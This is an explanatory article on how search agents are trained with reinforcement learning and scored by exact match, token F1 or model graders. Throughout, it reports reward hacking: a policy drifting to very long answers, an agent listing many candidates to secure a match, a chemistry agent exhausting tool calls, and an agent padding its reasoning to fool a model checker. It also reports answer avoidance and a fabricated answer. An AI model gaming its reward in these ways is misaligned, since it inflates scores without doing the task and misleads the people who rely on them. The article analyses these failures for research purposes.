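# Model graders as the reward for training question-answering agents

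## How a question-answering agent is trained and how its answers are scored

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and then answers a question. Developers usually start with a model that already writes fluent text and use reinforcement learning to improve its searching. The model attempts a question, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

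Several well-known search agents of early 2025 learned from scores computed by a few lines of code, which compared the agent's answer with a stored one word by word. Many developers now use a second language model, called a grader, to score answers. A grader can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the stored one, but it makes mistakes of its own. Researchers disagree about what a grader should reward, and about whether training on its scores makes agents more truthful or just better at getting high scores.

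### From question to reward

*Search-R1* is a convenient example because Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published whole transcripts. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, on two public collections of questions. Each question has a reference answer, which the dataset stores as correct. In one of their examples, the question is in what city and state the singer behind a women's fragrance named Curious was born, and the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi".

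The model being trained, called the policy, receives the question with a short instruction to reason first, search whenever it lacks knowledge, and put its final answer between two markers. In this example, the policy wrote that it needed to find out where the singer behind the fragrance was born, then wrote the query "Curious fragrance information" between another pair of markers. When the closing marker appears, a program pauses the policy, sends the query to the search engine, and adds the results to the text. By default, these are the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The policy then continues writing with those passages in its context. Here the passages named Britney Spears, so the policy searched for her birthplace and got a passage that gave it as McComb, Mississippi.

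The policy then ran a third search, on the location of McComb, stating that it still needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as self-verification, but the stated reason looks more like confusion. The policy then gave the right answer.

A rollout is one complete attempt, from first search to final answer. Each rollout is limited to a set number of actions, four by default. If the policy writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a fixed sentence telling it to rethink.

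A program then scores the rollout by extracting the text between the answer markers and comparing it with the reference answer. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and nothing else in the rollout affects the score. Jin and colleagues also gave the same question to a model trained without a search engine. It wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston", which scored 0. If it had guessed McComb, Mississippi with no evidence, it would have scored 1, the same as the rollout that looked up the answer.

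*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the same loop and the same instruction, and described the loop formally as a chain of decisions. At each step the policy has the question and everything retrieved so far, and it either searches, which adds passages to the history, or answers, which ends the rollout. Every query depends on the results of the queries before it, but the policy receives only one score for all of them, at the end of the rollout.

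### From reward to update

A reward of 1 does not tell the training program how much to change the policy. On an easy question a right answer is no news, while on a hard one it is worth reinforcing strongly. The program needs a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on this question. Jin and colleagues by default used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network, trained alongside the policy, predicts that baseline. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that does without the second network. Under GRPO the policy attempts the same question several times, and the group's own average is the baseline. Each rollout gets an advantage:

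advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. All tokens in a rollout (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) share one advantage, so training reinforces the needless search for McComb as much as the two useful ones. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training limits how far one update can move it and penalizes it for drifting away from a frozen reference model.

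Jin and colleagues sampled five rollouts per question in their GRPO runs. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 and 16 as the conventional group sizes. Suppose the policy attempts the fragrance question eight times and answers correctly twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, with k right answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.43. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero, so each of the two right rollouts is pushed up more strongly than each of the six wrong ones is pushed down.

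If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025) avoids this waste by discarding such groups and sampling more. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Groups with identical rewards are common. A policy that answers a question correctly one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. On a large set of mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44%. The share may well differ for search questions, but GRPO still learns from differences within a group, so a scoring rule matters most where it separates one attempt from another.

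The update should also exclude the tokens in retrieved passages, which are part of the rollout but come from the search engine rather than the policy. When Jin and colleagues excluded these tokens, their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.343 when they included them.

### Exact match and token F1

The comparison that gave the fragrance answer its 1 is exact match. Before comparing, the program tidies both strings, typically by lowering capitals and removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the":

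exact match = 1 if the tidied answer equals any tidied reference answer, otherwise 0

Token F1 is more lenient and gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

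Both measures come from the reading-comprehension benchmarks of the 2010s. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used them to score systems that answered questions by selecting text from a Wikipedia paragraph, and *ReCoRD* (2018) used nearly the same measures. String comparison suits that task because a right answer is always a piece of the passage. Even so, when Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was only 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches were about inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

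A search agent composes its answer freely, so it has many more ways to give a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. The table below compares four answers with their reference answers. The two about Obama respond to a question about who won the 2008 US presidential election.

| Agent's answer | Reference answer | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Barack Hussein Obama | Barack Obama | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
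| 6 May 1953 | 6 May 1952 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| The 44th US president | Barack Obama | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Weezer | The Blue Album | yes | 0 | 0 |

Obama's full name and title has four words and shares two with the two-word reference answer, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(4 + 2) = 0.67. The wrong date and its reference have three words each and share two, so F1 is again 2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67. F1 can give a correct answer with extra words the same score as a wrong answer because it counts the wrong year as just one word of three. It also ignores word order, so "Germany beat Brazil" scores 1 against the reference "Brazil beat Germany". The description of Obama by his office shares no words with his name, so it scores 0 on both measures.

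The last row is a real case from Search-R1. The question asked for the title of the debut album by the rock band Weezer. The title is *Weezer*, and "The Blue Album" is a nickname. The policy found a passage with this information and correctly answered "Weezer". Search-R1 lists the answer as a failure and explains that irrelevant passages can mislead the model, although the passage was relevant.

Partial credit can also make a wrong answer more likely once GRPO turns scores into advantages. For example, eight rollouts on the date question might include one with the right date, three that give 1953 for the year and four with unrelated answers. Under F1 the rewards are 1, 0.67 three times and 0 four times, with a mean of 0.375. The right date gets an advantage of about +1.6, and the three wrong dates get +0.75 each. Because the wrong dates scored above the group's average, training makes the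 wrong year more likely. Under exact match the same three rollouts would get a negative advantage.

Search-R1 used exact match as its reward, while *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used F1. *ReSearch* also gave a reward of 0.1 to rollouts with an F1 of zero if they followed the required format.

### Graders and their errors

A grader is a language model that scores answers. Papers also call it a judge, a verifier or a generative reward model, though "verifier" can also mean a string-matching program. In the simplest arrangement, called reference-based grading, the grader reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns a verdict of right or wrong. *VerifyBench* (2025) defines reference-free grading as computing a score from the question and the response alone, so the grader must judge quality or truth without a reference answer.

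An agent's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the scorer. Chen and colleagues trained their agents on F1 but evaluated them both by exact match and with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a reference-based grader. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article, one 7-billion-parameter agent scored 43.5% by exact match and 63.6% by the grader. Some of that 20-point gap must come from correct answers worded differently from the reference. Some may also come from wrong answers that the grader accepted, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

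A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that earn the reward and the false negative rate as the share of right answers that do not. The terms also apply to string matching, where "Weezer" was a false negative.

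Grader errors affect training through the advantage formula. If the grader rejects one of the two right answers in the earlier group of eight, the mean reward falls to 0.125 and the rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73. If the grader instead accepts both right answers and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, and the policy moves toward the wrong answer as strongly as toward the right ones. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including false positives.

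If the policy can produce such an error at will, the result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains search agents against a simulated search engine, reports an early instance. With exact match as the reward, the policy drifted toward very long answers, supposedly because they were more likely to contain the right one. This explanation is a little puzzling, because under the strict definition a long answer that merely contains the reference answer scores 0. It would fit a looser check for whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the text.

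Hallucination is a different fault, one in the agent's answer. It means presenting as fact a statement that is false or that the available evidence does not support. In another Search-R1 transcript, the question asked who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. After several searches failed to find the film, the policy wrote that it had "found out" that Sam Peckinpah directed both men in *The Wild Bunch*, and answered "Sam Peckinpah". None of the passages shown in the transcript supports that claim, and the reference answer was Louis King.

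The agent could instead have abstained by saying that it did not know or lacked evidence. Under exact match, an abstention earns 0, the same as the answer "Peckinpah", whereas a guess has some chance of earning 1.

### What to reward

Researchers disagree about how to fix the scoring of answers. Some defend string matching, even though it can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, because the reward takes little compute, stays fixed and is hard to manipulate with persuasive wording. Others want a grader to compare the answer's meaning with that of the reference answer, so that a correct answer is rewarded however it is worded. For long answers, which no single reference string can cover, some researchers have the grader apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. Another proposal is to reward an honest abstention more than a wrong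 guess. Some researchers would reward faithfulness, the agreement between the answer and the retrieved sources, by checking each claim against those sources.

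## The case for rewarding string matches

Defenders of string matching accept that it sometimes rejects a right answer, as it did with "Weezer". They argue that such errors are rare or avoidable on questions with short answers, and that a model grader would add worse errors.

### Cheap scores that wording cannot sway

Reinforcement learning requires many answers to be scored. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one training pass over 30,000 questions with eight rollouts each, which produces 240,000 answers. Comparing strings takes almost no computation, while a grader has to run a language model 240,000 times. String comparison also gives the same answer the same score every time, so other researchers can reproduce any reward exactly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which trains a search agent on a grader's scores, describes that reward as noisy.

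Persuasive wording has no effect on a string comparison. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to credit an agent for naming the right people, films or places in its reasoning, and first had a language model look for the names. The agent learned to earn credit by padding its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases that contained none of the names, so they used exact string matching instead. They give no figures for this preliminary experiment, and finding names in long reasoning is probably harder than comparing two short answers.

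Developers can also write questions to suit the scorer. Zhang and colleagues invented a world of fictional people, companies and cities, had a language model write about 3,600 encyclopedia pages on them, and generated over 41,000 questions from the links between pages. They kept a link only if at least 5 of 15 test queries found the page it led to. The whole set cost about $50. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), Huang, Hou and colleagues built 14,000 questions from real Wikipedia facts and stored other accepted forms of each answer, so that fewer right answers fail to match.

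Many wrong rewards come from problems in the data, and changing the scorer would not fix them. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, to audit the questions that Search-R1 was trained on, and it flagged 20.64% of them. Of all the questions, 12.75% have answers that change with time, such as India's rank among the world's economies. Another 4.71% are unclear, and 2.82% have a factual error, such as giving "Kwaheri" instead of "Rafiki" as the name of the monkey in *The Lion King*. A grader that follows the same reference answer will also reject "Rafiki". Only the remaining 0.36%, which mix languages, point to a fault in string matching itself, since a correct answer in Spanish scores 0 against an English reference. However, the audit did not count correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and the main complaint against string matching is that it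 rejects them.

### Training on F1, testing with a grader

String rewards stayed common after graders became available. Besides the systems already described, *DeepResearcher* (2025), *MemSearcher* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) and *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained on F1. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists string rewards and graders as the two common choices. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues still used F1, and *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) used exact match for both training and testing. A November 2026 guide to reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026), uses exact match and F1 for its search task.

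Several of these systems use one scorer for training and another for testing. SearchGym trains on F1 and tests with Qwen2.5-72B as a grader, and R1-Searcher does much the same with GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues, who built SearchGym, say they copied both choices from ASearcher, an earlier search agent, to keep results comparable. They also say their tests put matching meaning ahead of rigid string matching, so it is odd that they don't apply the same priority in training.

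Cost is probably one reason to train with string matches and test with a model grader, since testing needs thousands of verdicts and training needs hundreds of thousands. String-matching errors may also do less harm in training. If every rollout in a GRPO group gives the right answer in words that don't match, the policy misses a chance to learn from the question but isn't pushed towards a wrong answer. If one rollout writes "Barack Obama", which matches, and another writes "the 44th US president", which doesn't, training favours the name, and the policy gradually learns the style of answer that the dataset expects. Models without that training haven't learned the style, so a string-based test would understate their accuracy. A grader that wasn't used in training is also a useful check, because the policy has had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

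Agents trained with F1 as the reward can do well when a model grades their answers. SearchGym's 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 58.56% on seven benchmarks, compared with 54.64% for a version of ASearcher trained on the live web. Both learned from F1, so the result does not show whether training on a grader's verdicts would have worked better.

### The agent that stopped answering

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward, whereas most comparisons between systems also change the data, the prompt and the training method. They rebuilt Search-R1 with its original questions and search engine, and trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 3 billion parameters with PPO for 600 steps. Their prompt asked for searches and answers without written reasoning. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

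| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on F1 produced a lower F1 than training on exact match did. The F1 agent wrote slightly longer answers early on, and then its training collapsed. Its score dropped sharply as it answered a smaller share of the questions, while its accuracy on those it answered stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn 0, so the policy can settle into skipping the difficult reasoning and giving no answer.

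This explanation seems incomplete, because exact match has the same tie, and F1 even scores a partly right answer above no answer. Exact-match training stayed stable in this comparison, but it collapsed when Xu and colleagues used a prompt that required written reasoning. There too, the agent ended up refusing to answer or repeating itself. The tie makes answer avoidance possible, but something else must trigger it. Zhang and colleagues blame flawed questions for the collapse of the original Search-R1 after about 160 steps, but flawed questions alone cannot be enough, because Xu and colleagues got stable runs from the same question collections.

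Their remedy was to subtract a little from the reward when the agent skips a step:

reward = F1 − 0.1 × (1 if the agent never searched, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × (1 if it gave no answer, otherwise 0)

A rollout that searches and gives an entirely wrong answer earns 0. One that searches but never answers earns −0.1, and one that neither searches nor answers earns −0.2. A right answer from memory earns 0.9.

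Such small penalties can have a large effect. Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts on a hard question. All eight search, but four give wrong answers and four never answer. Under plain F1, if the wrong answers share no words with the reference, all eight rollouts get a reward of 0 and every advantage is zero. With the penalty for not answering, the mean reward is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1 and each rollout without an answer gets −1. PPO does not rescale rewards within a group, but the penalty still gives wrong answers a higher reward than no answer. The penalty also teaches the agent to guess when it has found nothing, which supporters of abstention rewards want to prevent.

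The penalties clearly rescued F1 training, but the evidence that F1 with penalties beats exact match is weak. With the larger model, F1 leads by 0.007, and nearly all of that lead comes from one benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Xu and colleagues do not report a run of exact match with the same penalties. When they replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler method, exact match scored 0.437 and F1 with penalties scored 0.442.

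*R1-Searcher* reported the opposite ranking, with plain F1 ahead of exact match. A difference in format rules may explain the disagreement. In many systems, a rollout without an answer breaks the required format and loses reward. The table below compares the rewards for no answer and a wrong answer after at least one search.

| Reward | No answer | Wrong answer, no shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, F1 | 0 | 0 |
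| Xu and colleagues, F1 with penalties | −0.1 | 0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0 | 0.1 |
| *DeepResearcher* | −1 | 0 |
| *R1-Searcher* | −2 | 0 |

A wrong answer earns more than no answer in every row except the first, where the two tie. This tie does not always lead to collapse. *ZeroSearch* used F1 with no format reward and found that its agents kept producing well-formed answers.

Answer avoidance lowered the reward, so it was not strictly reward hacking, but it shows that a string reward can leave room for unwanted behavior. Other policies have raised their reward by exploiting such gaps. *A²Search* (2025) trains agents to list several answers when a question is ambiguous, and computes F1 over whole answers instead of words. In one setting the reward was 0.8 + 0.2 × F1, so wrong extra answers lowered it only slightly, and the agent soon listed many answers to make sure that one matched.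 Doubling the weight on F1 to 0.4 kept the number of answers moderate. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) found a similar gap in a reward for chemistry agents. The reward counted the required tool calls that an agent made but did not penalize extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question, compared with an average of 3.15 in the reference solutions, and in 97% of attempts it used up its calls without answering. Penalizing unnecessary calls fixed the problem. Defenders of string rewards can fairly say that developers can see gaps like these in a short formula and close them, whereas nobody can find a model grader's weaknesses by reading its code.

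### Partial credit

Some developers adjust the partial credit that F1 gives. Like *ReSearch*, Yuan and colleagues give a reward of 0.1 to rollouts in the correct format whose answer shares no words with the reference. As a result, a rambling answer with an F1 of 0.05 gets less than an answer with no right words. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) instead gives 1 for an exact match, the F1 score if it is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. This cut-off removes credit for a few stray words, but a date with the wrong year still gets 0.67.

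Zhao, Li and colleagues look for partial success in the agent's reasoning. Their questions start out simple, such as who directed *Titanic*, and a program then replaces names with descriptions until the question asks for the director of the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. Developers normally discard the replaced names, but Zhao, Li and colleagues keep them as a checklist of entities. Their method, called E-GRPO, gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer a smaller amount:

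reward for a wrong answer = 0.3 × (share of entities named in the reasoning / highest share in the group)

If one rollout names both Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic*, a second that names only DiCaprio and answers wrongly earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Rollouts that break the format or run too long earn 0. The names must appear in the agent's own reasoning because agents often overlook a name on a page they retrieved.

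With Qwen2.5-72B grading the final answers, E-GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's average on seven benchmarks from 61.4% to 64.2%. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard web searches, a 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 6.3% to 9.3%, but a 30-billion-parameter agent gained only 0.6 points. When the weight on partial credit was 0.5 instead of 0.3, the smaller agent did worse on two of four hard benchmarks than it did with no partial credit. The formula does not penalize naming wrong entities, so a policy could in principle earn credit by listing candidates, and a low weight limits how much it could gain this way.

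An agent can also be rewarded for the evidence it gathers. R-Search prompts the agent to copy useful passages, in their original wording, into a separate block before answering. A second model, which is not trained, answers the question from that block, and the F1 of its answer is added to the agent's reward. The reward therefore uses a language model but is still scored by string comparison. Removing both the evidence block and its reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's F1 on HotpotQA from 64.4% to 61.9%, though this test cannot separate the effect of writing out the evidence from the effect of rewarding it. No term in the reward checks that the block keeps the original wording, so an agent could write its answer there for the second model to copy.

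Huang and colleagues reward retrieval more directly. They recorded which passages support each step of a question and credited the specific search that found one. Average F1 on seven benchmarks rose from 51.25% to 54.34%. When they instead added the same credit to the reward for the whole rollout, F1 reached only 52.64%, so crediting the specific search helps. They also tried a simpler signal, whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, but warn that the answer can appear in an unrelated passage. *QREF* (2026) similarly trains a model to rewrite search queries, rewarding it when the results contain the entities needed at that step.

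### Where string matching fails

These schemes make string rewards more informative, but the final answer still has to use the right words, and aliases cover only the variants that the developers thought of. Exact matching also rejects numbers that are nearly right. In *One Policy Is Enough*, only 57% of the numbers that agents reported matched the reference exactly, although 92% were within 1% of it. Adding an exact-match reward for those numbers made training less stable. A tolerance for rounding would fix that case, and *Learning to Program Retrievals* compares lists of numbers as sets so that order does not matter. Each fix works only for answers of a known type, and no such rule covers free-form descriptions.

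String matching cannot score long answers reliably. A correct 200-word report that contains a two-word reference answer has an F1 of 2 × 2/(200 + 2), or about 0.02. A longer reference answer would not solve the problem, because a report can share most of the reference's words and still reverse its conclusion by adding "not". *DeepResearcher* uses F1 because its questions have short reference answers, and notes that long answers may need a more sophisticated reward. *Rufus-Air* uses a model grader despite the grader's noise, and has it give partial credit for answers that are lists or descriptions.

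## The case for a model that compares meaning with a reference answer

A search agent may need many searches to find an answer, but checking that answer against a stored one takes a single comparison. Supporters of model graders base their case on this difference. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that deciding whether an answer means the same as the reference appears to be simple, and that inexpensive language models do it well enough. Such a model could recognise "the 44th US president" as Barack Obama, even if it is far worse at research than the agent it grades.

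### How a grader reaches a verdict

Several developers have copied or adapted the grading prompt of BrowseComp, which *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart of that benchmark, reprints. The grader receives the question, the agent's whole response and the reference answer. It then fills in a short form:

1. It copies the final answer out of the response, or writes "None" if the response has no exact final answer.
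2. It explains whether that answer differs in any meaningful way from the reference answer.
3. It writes "yes" if the two match, or if a number falls within a small margin of error. Any inconsistency or ambiguity means "no".
4. It notes how confident the agent said it was, and puts 100% if the agent gave no figure.

Having the grader extract an answer before it gives a verdict probably helps. A language model writes from left to right, so the grader has already chosen one answer by the time it judges, and an agent that mentions several candidates should find it harder to get credit for whichever one fits. In November 2026, *CORE* (2026) used a later version of this prompt with GPT-5.5 as the grader. In that version, the grader repeats the reference answer before reasoning about whether the two answers are "semantically equivalent".

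The BrowseComp prompt also forbids the grader to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, and the prompt from Wan and colleagues has a similar ban. A grader usually has no search engine, and its recall is least reliable on the obscure or recent facts that search agents have to look up. If it tried to answer the question itself, it might get the answer wrong and reject a correct one.

The BrowseComp prompt largely leaves it to the grader to decide what counts as a match. Wan and colleagues define a match in twelve rules. The agent's answer must mean the same as at least one reference answer, with no partial credit. Paraphrases, synonyms and minor typos are fine, a distance in kilometres can match one in metres, and dates can take any common format. A list must contain the same items as the reference, in any order unless the question specifies one. Extra text is allowed unless it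 contradicts the reference. Empty answers are marked wrong, as are answers that express uncertainty with phrases such as "maybe" or "I think". Used as a training reward, the rule against uncertainty would teach an agent to sound certain, because "I think it was Louis King" would earn 0 even if "Louis King" would earn 1.

A program then turns the verdict into a number. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) uses a typical rule, which gives a score of 1 if the grader's text contains the exact characters "correct: yes" and 0 otherwise. The agent's stated confidence does not affect the score. Model grading therefore still depends on a string match, which can misread the verdict. If the grader accepts an answer by writing "Correct: Yes", the program records a 0 because the capital letters don't match. If the grader rejected an answer by writing "incorrect: yes",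 the program would record a 1 because that text contains "correct: yes".

Developers know about these parsing failures. *UniCoRn* (2026) reworded its prompt so that its grader, a Qwen model, would reliably produce the line the program looks for. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) records an unreadable grade as "not attempted", as if the model being graded had declined to answer.

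An occasional verdict that the program can't read slightly lowers a benchmark average, but it can do more damage in training. Suppose eight rollouts all answer an easy question correctly. Every reward should be 1 and every advantage 0, leaving the policy unchanged. If the program can't read one verdict, that rollout gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of (0 − 0.875)/0.33, or about −2.65, while the other seven get about +0.38. The update then pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. Such failures should roughly cancel out over many questions if they are random, but not if one kind of answer, such as a very long one, tends to make the grader break the required format.

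### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Under yes-or-no grading, "I don't know" and a wrong name get the same grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third grade for SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

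| Grade | Definition | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Lacks part or all of the reference answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

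Naming both players counts as incorrect, which stops a model from listing candidates until one fits. The third grade separates a model that gives a wrong answer from one that says it can't answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on its runs of a revised version of the benchmark, Epoch AI calls saying so more desirable than answering wrongly, although it tells the models it tests that the exercise is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. In training, the third grade matters only if the developer rewards it differently from a wrong answer. If "correct" earns 1 and the other two grades earn 0, the policy learns the same thing it would from a yes-or-no verdict.

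How an incomplete answer is graded depends on the prompt. If a question asks for a full date and the model gives only the right year, Wei and colleagues' definitions classify the answer as "not attempted", because it is incomplete but doesn't contradict the reference answer. The shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists incomplete answers under "incorrect". If a developer penalizes wrong answers, an agent would therefore learn to handle partly known facts differently under the two prompts.

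Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for the answers that are hardest to grade. They ran the original SimpleQA grader ten times on each answer, with its output made more random, and read the answers whose grades varied most. Some were correct but added information or corrected an assumption in the question. In another case, the reference answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and the model's answer was three a minute, which is 180 an hour. Other answers could be read as either a refusal or a claim. For a question about how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model's answer was that the show never gives an exact number. That could be an honest refusal to guess or a false statement about the show, since the reference answer is 7.

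Haas and colleagues revised the benchmark to store an acceptable range with each numerical answer. The original prompt required a number to agree with the reference to its last significant figure, and gave examples that accept 115k, 120k and 124k but reject 113k. In the revised benchmark, the reference for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the grader accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Writing the questions takes more work, but the grader no longer has to decide how close an answer must be.

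### Answers that only a reader of meaning can match

To show what string rewards get wrong, Wan and colleagues compared F1 scores with the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, on 1,176 questions and answers. The table gives some of their examples.

| Reference answer | Agent's answer | Right? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56000 | 56,000 | yes | 0 |
| 2 (which stanza?) | Second | yes | 0 |
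| the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0 |
| one person (who decides in an autocracy?) | Autocrat | yes | 0 |
| akele | Akela | yes | 0 |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | no | 1.00 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |

These examples aren't all equally good evidence against string matching. The first looks like a programming mistake, because Wan and colleagues say that their F1 removes punctuation before comparing, and removing the comma from "56,000" would produce a perfect match. A list of number words would handle "Second". "Autocrat" is stronger evidence, because nobody could write a general rule that equates it with "one person", and a list of accepted aliases would have to anticipate it. Graders can also help in cases like the row with "akele", where the reference answer itself is misspelled, because a grader instructed to tolerate typos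 can overlook the error.

Wan and colleagues give no totals for these errors, so the examples show which kinds occur but not how often. The *ReSearch* agent's 20-point gap on HotpotQA suggests that correct answers are often rejected.

A grader can't repair a reference answer that is wrong or incomplete. Wan and colleagues found a question in their test benchmarks that asks where the film *The Beach* was shot, using a roundabout description of Thailand, and gives the island of Koh Phi Phi as the only answer. The production also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and a national park. An agent that answers "Phuket" will get 0 from both a string comparison and a grader that follows its instructions. Wan and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for such flaws, and kept only questions that are clear, whose listed answers are all correct, and that have no other correct answer. In their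 training data, the same filter removed 62% of the original questions and 39% of a newer, harder set. Both shares are much larger than the 20.64% that the SearchGym audit flagged in Search-R1's data, probably in part because the filter is stricter about alternative answers.

### Training on a grader's verdicts

Recognising more correct answers should improve training, but testing this requires experiments that change only the reward. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes one as a side experiment. Its agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers questions about pictures and can look up the picture itself or search the web with a text query. The normal reward combines exact match with a small bonus for correct format, and the reward for a correct answer is smaller if the agent searched for it, to discourage needless searches. For the experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced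 exact match with GPT-4o's verdict. The table compares the two agents. The search ratio is the number of searches an agent made as a percentage of the maximum allowed.

| Test set | Accuracy, exact-match reward | Accuracy, GPT-4o reward | Search ratio, exact-match reward | Search ratio, GPT-4o reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 59.1 | 62.1 | 83.4 | 88.9 |
| InfoSeek | 57.1 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 81.8 |
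| MMSearch | 55.6 | 61.9 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| SimpleVQA | 58.1 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 72.6 |
| LiveVQA | 48.5 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 76.9 |
| Average | 55.7 | 59.5 | 77.3 | 82.6 |

The agent trained on GPT-4o's verdicts did better on all five test sets. It also searched more on average, but that doesn't seem to be the reason. Its two largest gains came on MMSearch, where both agents searched about equally often, and on LiveVQA, where it searched less.

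A more serious problem with the accuracy figures is that GPT-4o also marked the tests, using the same prompt as in training. Only one of the two agents had been trained on GPT-4o's grades, so some of the 3.8-point gain could be skill at satisfying GPT-4o. A second grader for the tests would have helped to show how much. The experiment also used only a subset of the usual training data, with relatively few questions that the agent could answer without searching, so the gain might be different on the full set.

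Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to accepting correct answers that exact match would have rejected. They also warn that GPT-4o costs more, may be biased, and does poorly on questions beyond its own knowledge. Their prompt makes this last weakness worse because it tells GPT-4o to accept an answer with extra details only if those details are factually correct. The reference answer doesn't contain them, so GPT-4o has to rely on its own knowledge to check them.

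Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to search the live web, using either F1 or the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the reward, and repeated each setting three times. A different model, the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the tests on ten benchmarks. They report much better results with the grader's verdicts than with F1, but show this only as training curves. Their headline improvement, from 61.4% to 71.07%, also came from a different training algorithm, harder and cleaner questions, and a change that lets the agent recover from its own formatting errors at test time.

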